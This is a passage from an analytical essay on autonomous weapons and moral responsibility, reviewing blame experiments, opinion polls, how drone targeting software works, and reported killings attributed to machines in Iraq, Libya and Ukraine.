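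People thought the bombing about equally wrong in both versions. They held the robot less morally responsible than the human pilot, but its average rating was above the midpoint of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to it in Japan. Sparrow wrote in 2007 that we "typically baulk" at the idea of a morally responsible robot, but these participants mostly didn't, though they had been told that the robot made its own decisions.

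They also held the general more responsible for sending the robot than for sending Woods. The average reader of the robot version held the general more responsible than roughly three quarters of those who read about Woods did, and the difference was similar in all three countries. American and German participants' average blame ratings were near the midpoint of the scale for a general who had sent a human pilot, but clearly above it for one who had sent a robot.

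This is nearly the opposite of what the third scenario leads us to expect. EMEX2 is the kind of machine Sparrow had in mind, yet it made people more willing to blame the human who sent it. But Kneer and Christen conclude that people "partly exculpate" those higher up the chain of command who work with a robot. This conclusion makes sense only if we compare the general who sends a robot with a human pilot who drops the bomb himself, whom people held more responsible. Generals don't usually choose between sending a robot and flying the mission themselves, and people did not hold a general less responsible for sending a robot than for sending a human.

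The result may have more mundane explanations. Participants always rated the pilot first, so those who had just hesitated to blame a machine may have looked for a person to blame instead. Participants also read that Woods was experienced. If they thought the robot was less proven, they may have blamed the general for taking a reckless risk, which is an ordinary kind of negligence.

It is also doubtful that the experiment found a retribution gap. The average responsibility rating for the pilot and general together was above the midpoint and about the same in both versions, so participants wanted to hold somebody responsible. But there is a retribution gap only if nobody deserved the blame. If Himmelreich is right that commanders have enough control to answer for their robots, the participants blamed the right person. Kneer and Christen also asked only about responsibility, not punishment,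 and they acknowledge in a footnote that the evidence for a natural human desire for retribution is mixed.

### Handing a task to a machine

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) used real money instead of a story in *Hiding Behind Machines*. In 2019 they brought 149 people to a laboratory at a German university and gave them ten visual logic puzzles. Each person then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would determine another participant's bonus. For some the substitute was another person in the room, and for the rest it was an algorithm programmed to perform as well as the people there. The computer drew one of the ten answers at random, and the other participant received the bonus only if that answer was right.

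The people whose bonuses were at stake could raise or lower the payment of whoever had made the choice by up to 40 points, each worth ten cents. They had to say in advance what they would do depending on whether the chooser had delegated and whether the answer was right. On average they rewarded even wrong answers, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward.

After a wrong answer, people who had relied on their own work received an average of 7.29 points and those who had delegated to another person received 8.26, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the group with the algorithm, people who had relied on their own work received 8.53 points and those who had delegated received 12.96, a difference that would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. Feier and colleagues concluded that delegating to a machine softens punishment, while delegating to a person does not.

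The evidence for that contrast is weak, because the researchers tested each group separately and did not report a test of whether the groups differed. Their figures imply that chance alone would produce a contrast this large about one time in five. When the algorithm's answer was right, participants also gave 3.22 extra points to people who had delegated to it, though this difference was not statistically reliable. If the difference is real, participants may have liked the decision to use the algorithm regardless of the result, and most of the apparent leniency after failure would have nothing to do with excuses.

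In 2021 Feier and colleagues wrote that decision-makers could "rid themselves of guilt more easily" by delegating to machines. They had not asked whether anyone felt guilty, and in the published version of *Hiding Behind Machines* they wrote about evading punishment instead. Participants did not seem to choose machines to avoid punishment, either. About 56% delegated when the option was an algorithm and 46% when it was another person, a difference that chance could explain. Those who delegated were mainly people who thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

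People treated someone who had delegated to a machine more kindly in this experiment, but held such a person more responsible in Kneer and Christen's. The results may differ because a wrong answer to a puzzle is a mistake anyone might make, while the bombing was a war crime. It may be reasonable to rely on a machine that is as good as a person at puzzles, but much less reasonable to trust one with prisoners' lives. For armies that hope robots will shield their officers from blame, the military experiment is the better guide.

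### Whether blame is a fixed sum

Talk of shifting blame suggests that the total amount of blame is fixed, so that blaming the robot more means blaming its commander less. Researchers can test this only if they ask people to rate each party separately. The experiment on workplace failures and the mock trials of AI systems asked people to divide up the blame, so any increase in one party's share had to reduce another's.

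The best evidence that blame behaves like a fixed sum comes from *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025), which reports three studies with 628 people in all. Participants read stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine acted independently and both contributed to a harm. In the first two studies, people blamed an agent more if it had broken a norm than if it had followed it, and the difference was about the same for humans and machines. In the third, the more they blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. This held equally whichever agent was the machine, so a machine's fault excused a human no more than another human's fault would.

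The human and machine in Meier and colleagues' study were like two drivers who collide. If one of them ran a red light, that explains much of the crash, so the other is less to blame. A commander's position is different, since the robot was there only because the commander sent it. The worse the robot behaves, the worse the decision to send it may look, so the robot's fault can count against the commander as well as in the commander's favour.

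Other experiments suggest that people don't blame commanders less when a weapon is more autonomous. In *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2022) asked Americans about military strikes that killed civilians, and varied how autonomous the weapon was. With more autonomous weapons, people approved of the strike less and thought it less ethical, but they blamed the commanders and operators just as much. Similarly, in the experiment with the armed robot ABTAC, the version of the robot made little difference to how much people blamed the officer and the technician.

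*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) reports the clearest case of a human escaping some blame. In the study, 3,315 US residents each read about a harm in medicine or war that an AI program, a robot or a human had caused, either under a human's supervision or acting "completely autonomously". When the machine was completely autonomous, people held it more responsible and its supervisor less. But they also held everyone else connected with it, including its manufacturer, more responsible, so the blame can't simply have moved from the humans to the machine.

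The supervisor of a completely autonomous system presumably does little supervising, which would also explain why people blamed the supervisor less. They likewise blamed employers and supervisors less when a human agent had acted autonomously. An officer who had stopped watching a robot might therefore attract less blame for failing to intervene, but people could still ask who decided that nobody needed to watch it.

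Blame is therefore not, in general, a fixed total divided among the parties. Kneer and Christen did find the same total blame for pilot and general whether the pilot was a human or a robot, but the robot received less blame than the human pilot, and the general received more when the pilot was a robot. Most of these results make sense if people judge each party by what it did and should have done, and let one party's fault excuse another only when it reduces what the other is responsible for. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, people would excuse a commander most when a well-tested robot does something no one could have foreseen, which is the case Sparrow thought hardest.

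### Punishing a machine for no purpose

Lima and colleagues also asked whether people want to punish the machine, which Kneer and Christen had not asked. On a scale from 0 to 3, participants rated the punishment machines deserved at 1.42 on average, compared with 2.41 for humans. They rated machines at 1.48 for responsibility but only 0.54 for awareness of what they were doing. A second survey of 244 people, chosen to resemble the US population, had similar results.

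Participants wanted to punish machines they thought barely aware, yet mostly doubted that punishment would work. On a scale from −2 to 2, their average rating was −0.89 for the idea that it would achieve retribution and −0.75 for the idea that it would deter the machine from future offences. They also opposed letting machines own assets, which a machine would need to pay compensation, or have the physical independence that a prison sentence takes away.

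Reform was the only purpose respondents thought punishment might serve, with an average rating of 0.55. Lima and colleagues suggest that people could have reform in mind when they say a machine should be punished. An engineer correcting a faulty robot would be an example. But the study's data count against this explanation, because respondents who thought reform possible did not tend to favour more punishment (the correlation was −0.02). Those who expected deterrence or retribution did, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.28.

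Perhaps participants used "punish" to express that something seriously wrong had happened, much as the advocates of machine guilt propose that we should. Many others assigned the machine no punishment, so participants disagreed more than the average suggests. The result does support Danaher's guess that the urge to punish can outlast any belief that punishing would do good. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues that such intuitions can't justify retribution when nobody is a clear candidate for blame, and that we should take responsibility for having these intuitions as we might for an implicit bias. If so, the retribution gap requires us to manage our urge to punish, and doesn't oblige anyone to find a culprit.

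### What people have against autonomous weapons

Recent polls consistently find that people want humans to decide. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. In every country, people were least accepting of a system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. People who rejected machine killing on principle were not much more hostile to the other uses, such as analysing satellite images. The strongest predictor of support for military AI overall was the belief that AI benefits society.

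Two American polls coincided with a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over military uses of the company's models. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a survey for a technology think tank, found that 79% of adults wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force. It also found that 21% favoured developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 49% favoured research without deployment. In the *National Tracking Poll* (2026), commissioned by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, 57% opposed ever letting AI weapons "decide on their own when to take a human life" and 29% were in favour.

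However, opposition depends on the question. A 2025 Gallup survey found that 48% of Americans opposed developing such weapons. According to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39% were in favour, and opinion changed when people imagined that another country was already working on them.

Neither ARI nor Jungherr and colleagues asked who should answer for the deaths. People may want a human to decide because a human can be held to account, or because they expect a human to make fewer mistakes. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tried to separate these reasons. They told 999 Americans about a commander who could attack an insurgent camp in a Nigerian village with either a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. With no further information, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone.

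Telling people that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents doubled the odds that they would choose the autonomous one. The odds rose another tenfold when the autonomous drone was slightly less likely to make the mistake. But adding that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no detectable difference. Participants seldom mentioned responsibility when they explained their choices in their own words.

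People do see the difficulty of holding someone responsible when it is pointed out. In a separate sample of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths if the drone was autonomous, and 55% said the same about moral responsibility. Those who thought so were no more or less likely to prefer the autonomous drone. This may explain an apparent conflict with a 2020 Ipsos poll, in which about 53% of opponents of autonomous weapons agreed that the weapons would be unaccountable. They may have been agreeing with a reasonable objection that was not their own reason for opposing the weapons.

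The discomfort in Sparrow's third scenario therefore seems to exist, but it is milder than Sparrow described. Most people in this sample found responsibility harder to assign for an autonomous weapon, yet Americans in the 2022 experiment blamed commanders as much as ever.

The same sample gives less support to Sparrow's argument from respect, which relies on a widespread feeling that killing by robot is contemptuous. Although 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to kill someone than for a remote pilot to do it, 71% saw no difference for human dignity. Some of that 71% may have thought both ways of killing were undignified. Still, the prospect of fewer civilian deaths moved people much more. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a newer experiment by Rosendorf and others in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China.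 People in all four countries responded similarly to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

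## What military robots in service do and what they lack

The polls asked about weapons that decide on their own when to kill. Whether any weapon in service fits that description depends on what it does between launch and impact, and on how much of that people decided beforehand.

### From launch to impact

When a drone hunts for vehicles without an operator, people decide where it will search, which categories of target it may attack, how long it may keep looking and which warhead it carries. Long before that, engineers collect and label pictures of tanks, lorries and other objects. They use these to train a neural network, a program that adjusts its internal numbers until its labels agree with the engineers'. Training determines which patterns of light and shade count as a tank, without anyone writing those patterns down.

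The network processes what the camera or radar picks up over the search area. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, divides this work into three steps. The software detects a possible target, classifies it as whatever it most likely is, and tracks it as it moves. The categories can be fairly specific. Software from the Ukrainian company ZIR System can label infantry, civilian cars, minivans, lorries, artillery, air defence systems, armoured vehicles and tanks.

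If several objects match, the software needs a rule for choosing one, such as the nearest, the clearest match or the highest on a priority list. Guidance software then steers the drone into the chosen object, correcting for wind and the target's movement.

| Step | What people fixed | What the machine settled |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The pictures and their labels | Which visual patterns count as each category |
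| Launch | Area, target categories, time limit, warhead | Nothing |
| Labelling | The possible labels, and how close a match must be | The label for each object, rightly or wrongly |
| Choice among matches | The rule for choosing | Which particular object satisfies the rule |
| Final approach | That the drone should hit the chosen object | The exact path and moment of impact |

The machine does play a part in selecting the target, because no person picked the particular lorry. But if the rule is to attack the nearest one, a change in the wind could change which driver dies without providing much of a reason to kill that driver. The machine can also depart from what people wanted by misidentifying an object, but only by mistake.

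Investigators can sometimes find out after an attack what part people played in the decision to kill. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that the Russian drone that attacked the petrol station carried unencrypted recognition software, so Ukrainian investigators could read the code that determined what it looked for.

### Guns, loitering munitions and guidance modules

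The oldest of the main types in service is the close-in defence gun, such as the Phalanx. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, explains that an operator normally identifies the incoming missile or aircraft and fires at it. If too many arrive at once, the operator can switch on an automatic mode, in which the computer targets and fires, and can stop it with an override switch. More than two dozen armed forces besides those of the United States have such guns.

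The peace organisation PAX writes in *Increasing complexity* (2023) that such systems have caused relatively little concern because the user is close by, can see what is going on and can turn the weapon off. The weapon also has a simple target profile, projectiles in the sky. Even under these favourable conditions, air defences make fatal mistakes. Horowitz recalls that in 2003 an American Patriot battery, a much larger air defence weapon, shot down allied aircraft, and that nobody was held personally responsible for the malfunction.

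Loitering munitions work further from their users. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* defines them as expendable uncrewed aircraft that can use their sensors to hover over, detect and explode into targets. Russian military planners expect to use them up to 40 kilometres behind the enemy's front line, according to Kaushal and Cranny-Evans's *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (2026). The Israeli Harpy searches for a certain type of radar and destroys it. Horowitz points out that it will do this whether the radar is on a military base or on top of a school. The Harpy is quite predictable only because it responds to almost nothing about its target except the type of radar.

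Operators leave less to Russia's Lancet than to the Harpy. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, CSIS, April 2026) describes how a separate reconnaissance drone finds possible targets and sends video to a ground station. The target is chosen there, and the Lancet receives the target's coordinates and picture. One Lancet operator said that in the last phase he could switch on a feature called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job". But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of a Lancet hitting a fast naval drone thought a person had probably steered the Lancet all the way in.

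The third type is an ordinary drone with an AI guidance module, a small camera and computer that takes over at the end of the flight. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes one for $50 to $100. A pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the video and flips a switch. A red square appears around the target, and the software flies the drone the rest of the way. Armies want this because jammers often cover the 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, so pilots tend to lose contact just before the strike. The 2025 CSIS study gives an average lock-on distance of about one kilometre in combat and up to two kilometres in good conditions.

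According to the same study, such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. The study also reports that units now use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The gain is smaller for the best pilots, who already hit 30–50% of the time. The study drew on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, and manufacturers have an interest in high numbers. Hit rates also do not measure how well a machine tells soldiers from civilians, because in these attacks a person has usually chosen the target already.

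Some weapons in Sparrow's 2007 paper were meant to decide more than these modules do. The US Air Force was developing LOCAAS, a small jet-powered weapon that would search 33 square miles for missile launchers and armoured vehicles, identify a target, choose one of three warhead settings and attack. The American BAT homed in on tanks by their sound. The US Army was also planning a largely robotic force for 2012, though its programme manager assured Sparrow that a human would approve any use of lethal force. Much of the change since then has been in price and quantity, and software that recognises vehicles now fits on drones cheap enough to be expendable.

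### How often a person still confirms the target

In Ukraine in early 2025, a person nearly always made the decision to kill. The CSIS study found that fielded AI did little more than recognise and track objects, and that humans still decided whether to attack. Ukraine's armed forces used the term "last-mile navigation" for guidance that starts after the operator has confirmed the target. Even this guidance was rare. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly two million drones it built that year. Bondar told Nover that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*).

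AI guidance then spread quickly. Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted it on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The newsletter Trench Art reports that large-scale use began in 2025 on short-range drones and in 2026 on longer-range fixed-wing ones. A person normally confirms the target before the guidance starts, so wider use need not mean fewer human confirmations.

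The person confirming a target may no longer be able to see it, though. In Martyshchenko's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Radio Svoboda report whose title means roughly "Found it, hit it, with no operator", one user says that the AI can spot and box a target from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it. A pilot who approves a square around something they can't make out is relying on the software's label. The pilot still makes the decision, much as a gunner does when firing on a scout's report, but knows less about the target than the word "confirmed" suggests.

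By April 2026 there was a probable exception, a Russian drone called the V2U. CSIS concluded that Russia had "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system". Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted V2Us found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them, but enough computing power to run recognition software. The drones had also picked targets independently and flown in groups that seemed to coordinate using visual markings. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, an investigation of Russian long-range weapons by AIN with the Molfar Intelligence Institute, adds that Ukrainian intelligence has reported drones and cruise missiles that can search for targets and choose among them.

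The missing communication parts are good evidence that nobody approved the V2U's final choice of target, but we can learn little from them about how the drone made it. Both a weapon that dives at the first match and one that compares every vehicle in a town could lack a radio link. Nobody can call a V2U back, but people still decide what it looks for and where to send it. That helps to reconcile the CSIS finding with the view in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025) that weapons completely beyond human control are largely a conceptual possibility.

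### Surrender, wounds and the towed bus

ZIR's published categories don't include surrendered soldiers. A soldier with his hands up would presumably be classified as infantry, which is accurate but leaves out his surrender. Engineers could improve on this by using existing methods to train a network on pictures of raised hands and white flags. Sparrow mentions another proposal, that combatants carry a "surrender beacon" to signal when they have stopped fighting. This might work better for tanks and ships than for frightened individuals who have lost their equipment.

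Even a drone that recognised white flags perfectly might attack a soldier who surrendered after it had locked on, because its guidance module keeps following whatever is in the target square. If jamming has cut the link to the operator, the attack can be stopped only if the software keeps checking for surrender until the end. Engineers could add such checks too. A bullet can't be called back either, but a drone that locks on from a kilometre away may give its target time to surrender, which a bullet does not.

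Wounds are harder to recognise. Sparrow compares a badly injured soldier, lying alone and unconscious, with one lying still in ambush. A warship that has lost its guns, or whose whole crew is busy keeping it afloat, may also look the same on radar as one that can fight. Humans can often tell the difference from the context and from knowing how people behave. Sparrow found it hard to imagine a computer doing so without human-level general intelligence. Training on more pictures of wounded soldiers might help somewhat, but training on images can't teach a computer to distinguish two situations that produce the same image.

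Context can make an attack wrong even when the machine has labelled everything correctly. In the 2010 interview, Sparrow gave the example of an enemy tank, normally a lawful target, that "has recently started towing a bus full of school children". A recognition network could correctly identify the tank with high confidence. Engineers could add buses to its categories and a rule against attacking any tank attached to one, which would save these children. That rule wouldn't save people sheltering behind a tank, or people its crew was digging out of a collapsed building, unless someone had foreseen those cases too. Whether a more general AI could handle unforeseen cases is a research question, and the programs now on drones are small ones that run on cheap chips.

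According to Sparrow, John Canning of the US Naval Surface Warfare Center proposed that robots should attack only people holding weapons, or only the weapons themselves. This proposal runs into similar trouble. The robot would have to tell a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, though better cameras and more training should help with that. But recognizing a weapon may not be enough to identify a legitimate target. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow notes that men in many war zones carry guns as a matter of honour, and that old tanks sometimes stand in playgrounds for children to climb on.

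The law of proportionality forbids attacks that would kill too many civilians for the military advantage they bring. Counting the civilians near a tank is a task for sensors and recognition software, which engineers can expect to improve. But how many deaths would be too many depends, according to Sparrow, on factors including what destroying the tank is meant to achieve, whether there are other ways to achieve it, what would follow from waiting, and whether the chance would come again. A drone's camera can't show any of this. A commander could set a limit before launch and program the drone to abandon the attack if it counts more civilians than that. The judgement would then be the commander's, and it would get less reliable the longer the drone searched, because it would hold only while circumstances stayed roughly as the commander had expected.

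Armed forces can avoid many of these problems by restricting where they use the weapons. Submarine warfare involves few civilians. In air combat, or in attacks on artillery and air defences, military targets are fairly easy to identify, and Sparrow wrote in 2016 that existing systems could already do this reliably. He thought that confining robots to a carefully marked "kill box" might greatly reduce the risk of unlawful attacks, though he saw no easy way for them to recognise people who were hors de combat even there. The trend, however, has been towards less confined weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) contrasts older defensive systems, often fixed in place, with newer ones that cover larger areas for longer and may have more complex target profiles.

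### Aims, reasons and refusals

A weapon that recognised every surrender and every school bus might still be only an excellent tool. Under the most demanding accounts of deciding, a machine must also have aims of its own and act for reasons, and the weapons in service are much further from meeting those requirements than from recognising surrenders and school buses.

No published description of a real weapon includes anything like the vengeful motive of Sparrow's imaginary aircraft. The V2U flies, chooses targets and coordinates with other drones to carry out the mission that people gave it. LOCAAS would have chosen its warhead setting, but only to destroy the kinds of target the Air Force had listed. Better engineering of this kind makes machines better at finding ways to achieve the goals people set for them, and there is no obvious point at which that would give them goals of their own.

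The machines do change with experience, in a way. Armies disguise their vehicles and put out inflatable decoys, so engineers have to retrain recognition networks repeatedly. The Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt offers a system called Mushtra-E, which CSIS says automates the whole cycle. It takes in new images from the user's own drones, checks them, retrains the network and reinstalls it. This slightly resembles the revising of beliefs that Sparrow required in 2007, but it changes what the network labels as a tank, not whether the drone should attack tanks. To revise that aim, a machine would need to represent it as something it could question, and retraining on more pictures of tanks doesn't add that ability.

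Weighing reasons looks more achievable. The 2025 CSIS study describes software that ranks targets by threat, closeness to friendly troops and fit with the mission, although the systems then in use were more basic. Such a program weighs some considerations against others, but people choose those considerations, and the program can't take any other fact into account. Investigators couldn't test whether a current guidance module is moved by reasons, in Dennett's sense, because it has no way to take in a fact such as the arrival of a unit with room for prisoners.

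Present weapons also refrain from attacking under conditions that people programmed, for instance when they find no match, run out of time or are overridden. According to Horowitz, a soldier may spare an enemy who is still a lawful target but is putting down a weapon or looks about to surrender, whereas a robot would follow its order and kill him. To show the same restraint, a drone would have to hold off despite a clear match and a working lock, when no rule required it to. Observers would then have to rule out a fault, which is the more likely explanation in a weapon that fails to hit its target a fifth to a third of the time.

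The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that would build the relevant ethical rules into the weapon. It could make a weapon hold its fire more often, which would be worth having, but the weapon would still be following a rule that someone had written each time it did so. Sparrow objects that ethics is not a list of rules with a settled order of priority. Whether a killing is murder depends on concepts such as intention, rights and legitimacy, and a machine that couldn't apply them couldn't reliably tell which rule fitted the case.

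Other writers suggest that a robot should contact a person whenever it meets a situation its programming can't resolve. This requires the communications link that autonomous weapons are supposed to do without. Sparrow adds that recognising an ethical question as difficult takes as much understanding as answering it. That seems too strong, because software can flag a blurred image or a poor match without understanding anything. But the towed bus illustrates his concern, because the software would find an excellent match for a tank and nothing would trigger a call to a person.

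These machines also show no sign of being conscious. An engineer can explain what they do without mentioning experience, but this proves little, since a sufficiently detailed account of a human brain might not mention it either. The software's civilian origins are better evidence. The American company Skydio developed its tracking software for consumer drones that followed athletes, and later adapted it for military use. CSIS thinks the Lancet's "Ira" is probably the same software as IRRA, which the manufacturer's civilian drones use to look for fires, floods and damaged energy installations. Hardly anyone suspects that a drone filming a skier is aware of the skier. Using similar software against a tank has far more serious consequences, but it gives no new reason to suspect awareness. Sparrow's comparison with a landmine therefore still fits these weapons.

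### Arkin's comparison with human soldiers

Arkin replies to much of this by arguing that critics hold robots to the wrong standard. He thinks a robot has to do better than human soldiers, who often behave badly, even if it fails to recognise some surrenders and some civilians. Sparrow agrees that Arkin makes this point persuasively, with evidence about American soldiers in Iraq. Arkin expects future robots to have better sensors and to combine information faster than soldiers do. He says they could also take greater risks to make sure of a target, since losing a robot matters less than losing a soldier. He also expects that they wouldn't kill out of fear or anger, or fall into the biases that distort human judgement.

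Sparrow answers that where innocent lives are at stake, the relevant standard might be perfection. If a soldier deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants, it is no defence that other soldiers in similar circumstances kill three. We can reasonably expect soldiers to obey the rules perfectly, even though they seldom do. Sparrow argues that using a machine we can't reasonably expect to obey them would be defensible only if the number of civilian deaths were all that mattered, and many people reject that view of the ethics of war.

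The word "expect" can mean either demand or predict here. We demand that soldiers obey, but any general who sends out a hundred thousand of them can predict that some will commit crimes. If such a prediction were enough to rule out robots, it would rule out armies too. Sparrow could reply that we can demand obedience from soldiers, and blame those who disobey, because each soldier is able to obey, but that it makes no sense to demand that a drone respect a surrender it can't recognise. This reply is strong for present weapons in a town full of civilians. It is weaker for a robot that hunts submarines, because Sparrow concedes that in such restricted settings robots might prove more reliable than people at telling lawful targets from unlawful ones.

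Arkin's claim is also mostly about machines that armies might build later. To test the claim on the V2U, researchers would need to know how many civilians it kills per attack, and how many die per attack when human pilots choose the targets under similar conditions. The hit rates for guided drones can't replace those figures.

If the figures did favour the robots, that would be a serious argument for using them, but it wouldn't show that they decide anything. Good sensors and the absence of panic could save many civilians even if the machine had no aims of its own and didn't understand what death is. The lack of emotion that helps make Arkin's robot safer may even count against its being a decision-maker, since a robot that can't shoot a prisoner in anger also can't take pity on a soldier who looks about to surrender.

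## Reported killings in which the machine was said to have decided

Reporters, officers and campaigners have said that a drone made the decision in at least three attacks since 2020, though no weapon in service seems to have aims of its own. By comparison, when a weapon launched missiles without an order in 2003, investigators did not describe this as a decision by the machine.

### Patriot missiles in 2003

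On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both airmen. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot.

In 2004, a board of inquiry at the British Ministry of Defence published its account of the first incident. The battery's computer had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The aircraft did not answer the electronic challenge that identifies friendly planes, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew thought they were under attack, had about a minute to respond, and fired. The computer's criteria for recognising such missiles covered models from all over the world, and the board thought they should have been narrowed to those Iraq was likely to have.

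People had less to do with the second launch. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, the crew's screens showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order anyone to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

In the first case, people set the criteria and fired, and the computer only classified the aircraft. In the second, the computer also determined that missiles should be launched. Yet when a task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005, it explained the accident by design and training, citing the system's largely automatic operation and operators who were "trained to trust the system's software". Nobody was held personally responsible, as Horowitz noted, but the investigators did not hold the computer responsible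 either.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at a target and explodes. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya reported on fighting in 2020, as forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar retreated from around Tripoli. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" convoys and retreating fighters. It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

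New Scientist reported this in May 2021 under the cautious headline "Drones may have attacked humans fully autonomously for the first time". The New York Post said that a killer drone had "hunted down a human target" without "being told to". This reverses what the panel wrote, because a weapon that people have programmed to attack has been told to attack, even if nobody is in contact with it at the time.

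It is doubtful that anyone died in an autonomous attack. The panel's "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary remotely piloted drone hit any particular convoy, and the panel identified no one whom a Kargu-2 had killed. Its remark about data connectivity describes what the weapon could do, not how its operators used it that week. The chief executive of STM, the manufacturer, told Nikkei Asia that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had an obvious reason to say so, and it had earlier advertised the drone's machine learning. Since we don't know which mode the operators used, we can't say what they fixed in advance and what they left to the machine.

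### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

New Scientist returned to the subject in June 2026 with a stronger headline, *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The article's source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center. At a press event hosted by Ukraine's embassy in London, he described a single test in 2024 near the cities of Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar.

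According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, operators programmed ten quadcopters to fly three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model looked for targets. The operators had no link to the drones and received no video. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that people learned the result by later flying piloted drones over the area, and concluded that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

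So nobody watched the attacks. Someone inferred the deaths from what was left, on a stretch of the front where artillery and piloted drones were also killing people. Gerald Mako points out in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Ukraine officially prohibits using AI in the final stage of an attack. It is also unclear how close Kokhanovskyy was to the events, because AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* treats the drones as his company's, whereas *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) reports that Aero Center was not involved.

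Kokhanovskyy also has an interest in the matter. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants Ukraine to relax its rules and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, which for now needs a person only at the last step. The story could still be true. Engineers could have assembled drones like the ones he described by 2024, and a former Ukrainian defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has since said that Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Crimea. But Kokhanovskyy's account is still the only evidence for the deaths.

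Some who repeated the story were less careful. An entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test*, calls the test "the first confirmed instance" of AI systems causing deaths in combat. The entry is labelled as AI-generated and as not representing the OECD's official views. The staff of Small Wars Journal wrote "if true", but then described a machine killing someone through "a decision made entirely on its own". Tom's Hardware wrote of people killed "at the sole discretion of an AI".

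"Discretion" is an odd word for this weapon, because someone with discretion can spare a person as well as kill them, and Kokhanovskyy's point was that these drones would spare nobody. "Everything it sees will be killed", he said, and AVBrief quotes him as limiting this to whatever was "in this particular area". The drones' software must have decided something, since it had to tell a soldier or a truck from a tree stump. But an order to attack everything in an area leaves a machine less to decide than an order to attack only officers, or only soldiers who haven't surrendered. The people who gave the order had already decided that anyone the drones could find would be killed. Kokhanovskyy seemed to see it that way too, since he said "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", much as someone might talk about laying mines.

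### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is much better for the Russian drone that killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on the morning of 6 July 2026. It was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing aircraft that looks like a large model plane. It was flying towards a petrol station in a group of about six when, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a student aged 19; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

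Most of what the public knows about how the drone worked comes from Kramer's investigation for The New York Times, published seven weeks later. He relied on Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage of this and other strikes. They said that people chose the station and the software selected the object to hit from the kinds engineers had trained it to recognise, such as propane tanks.

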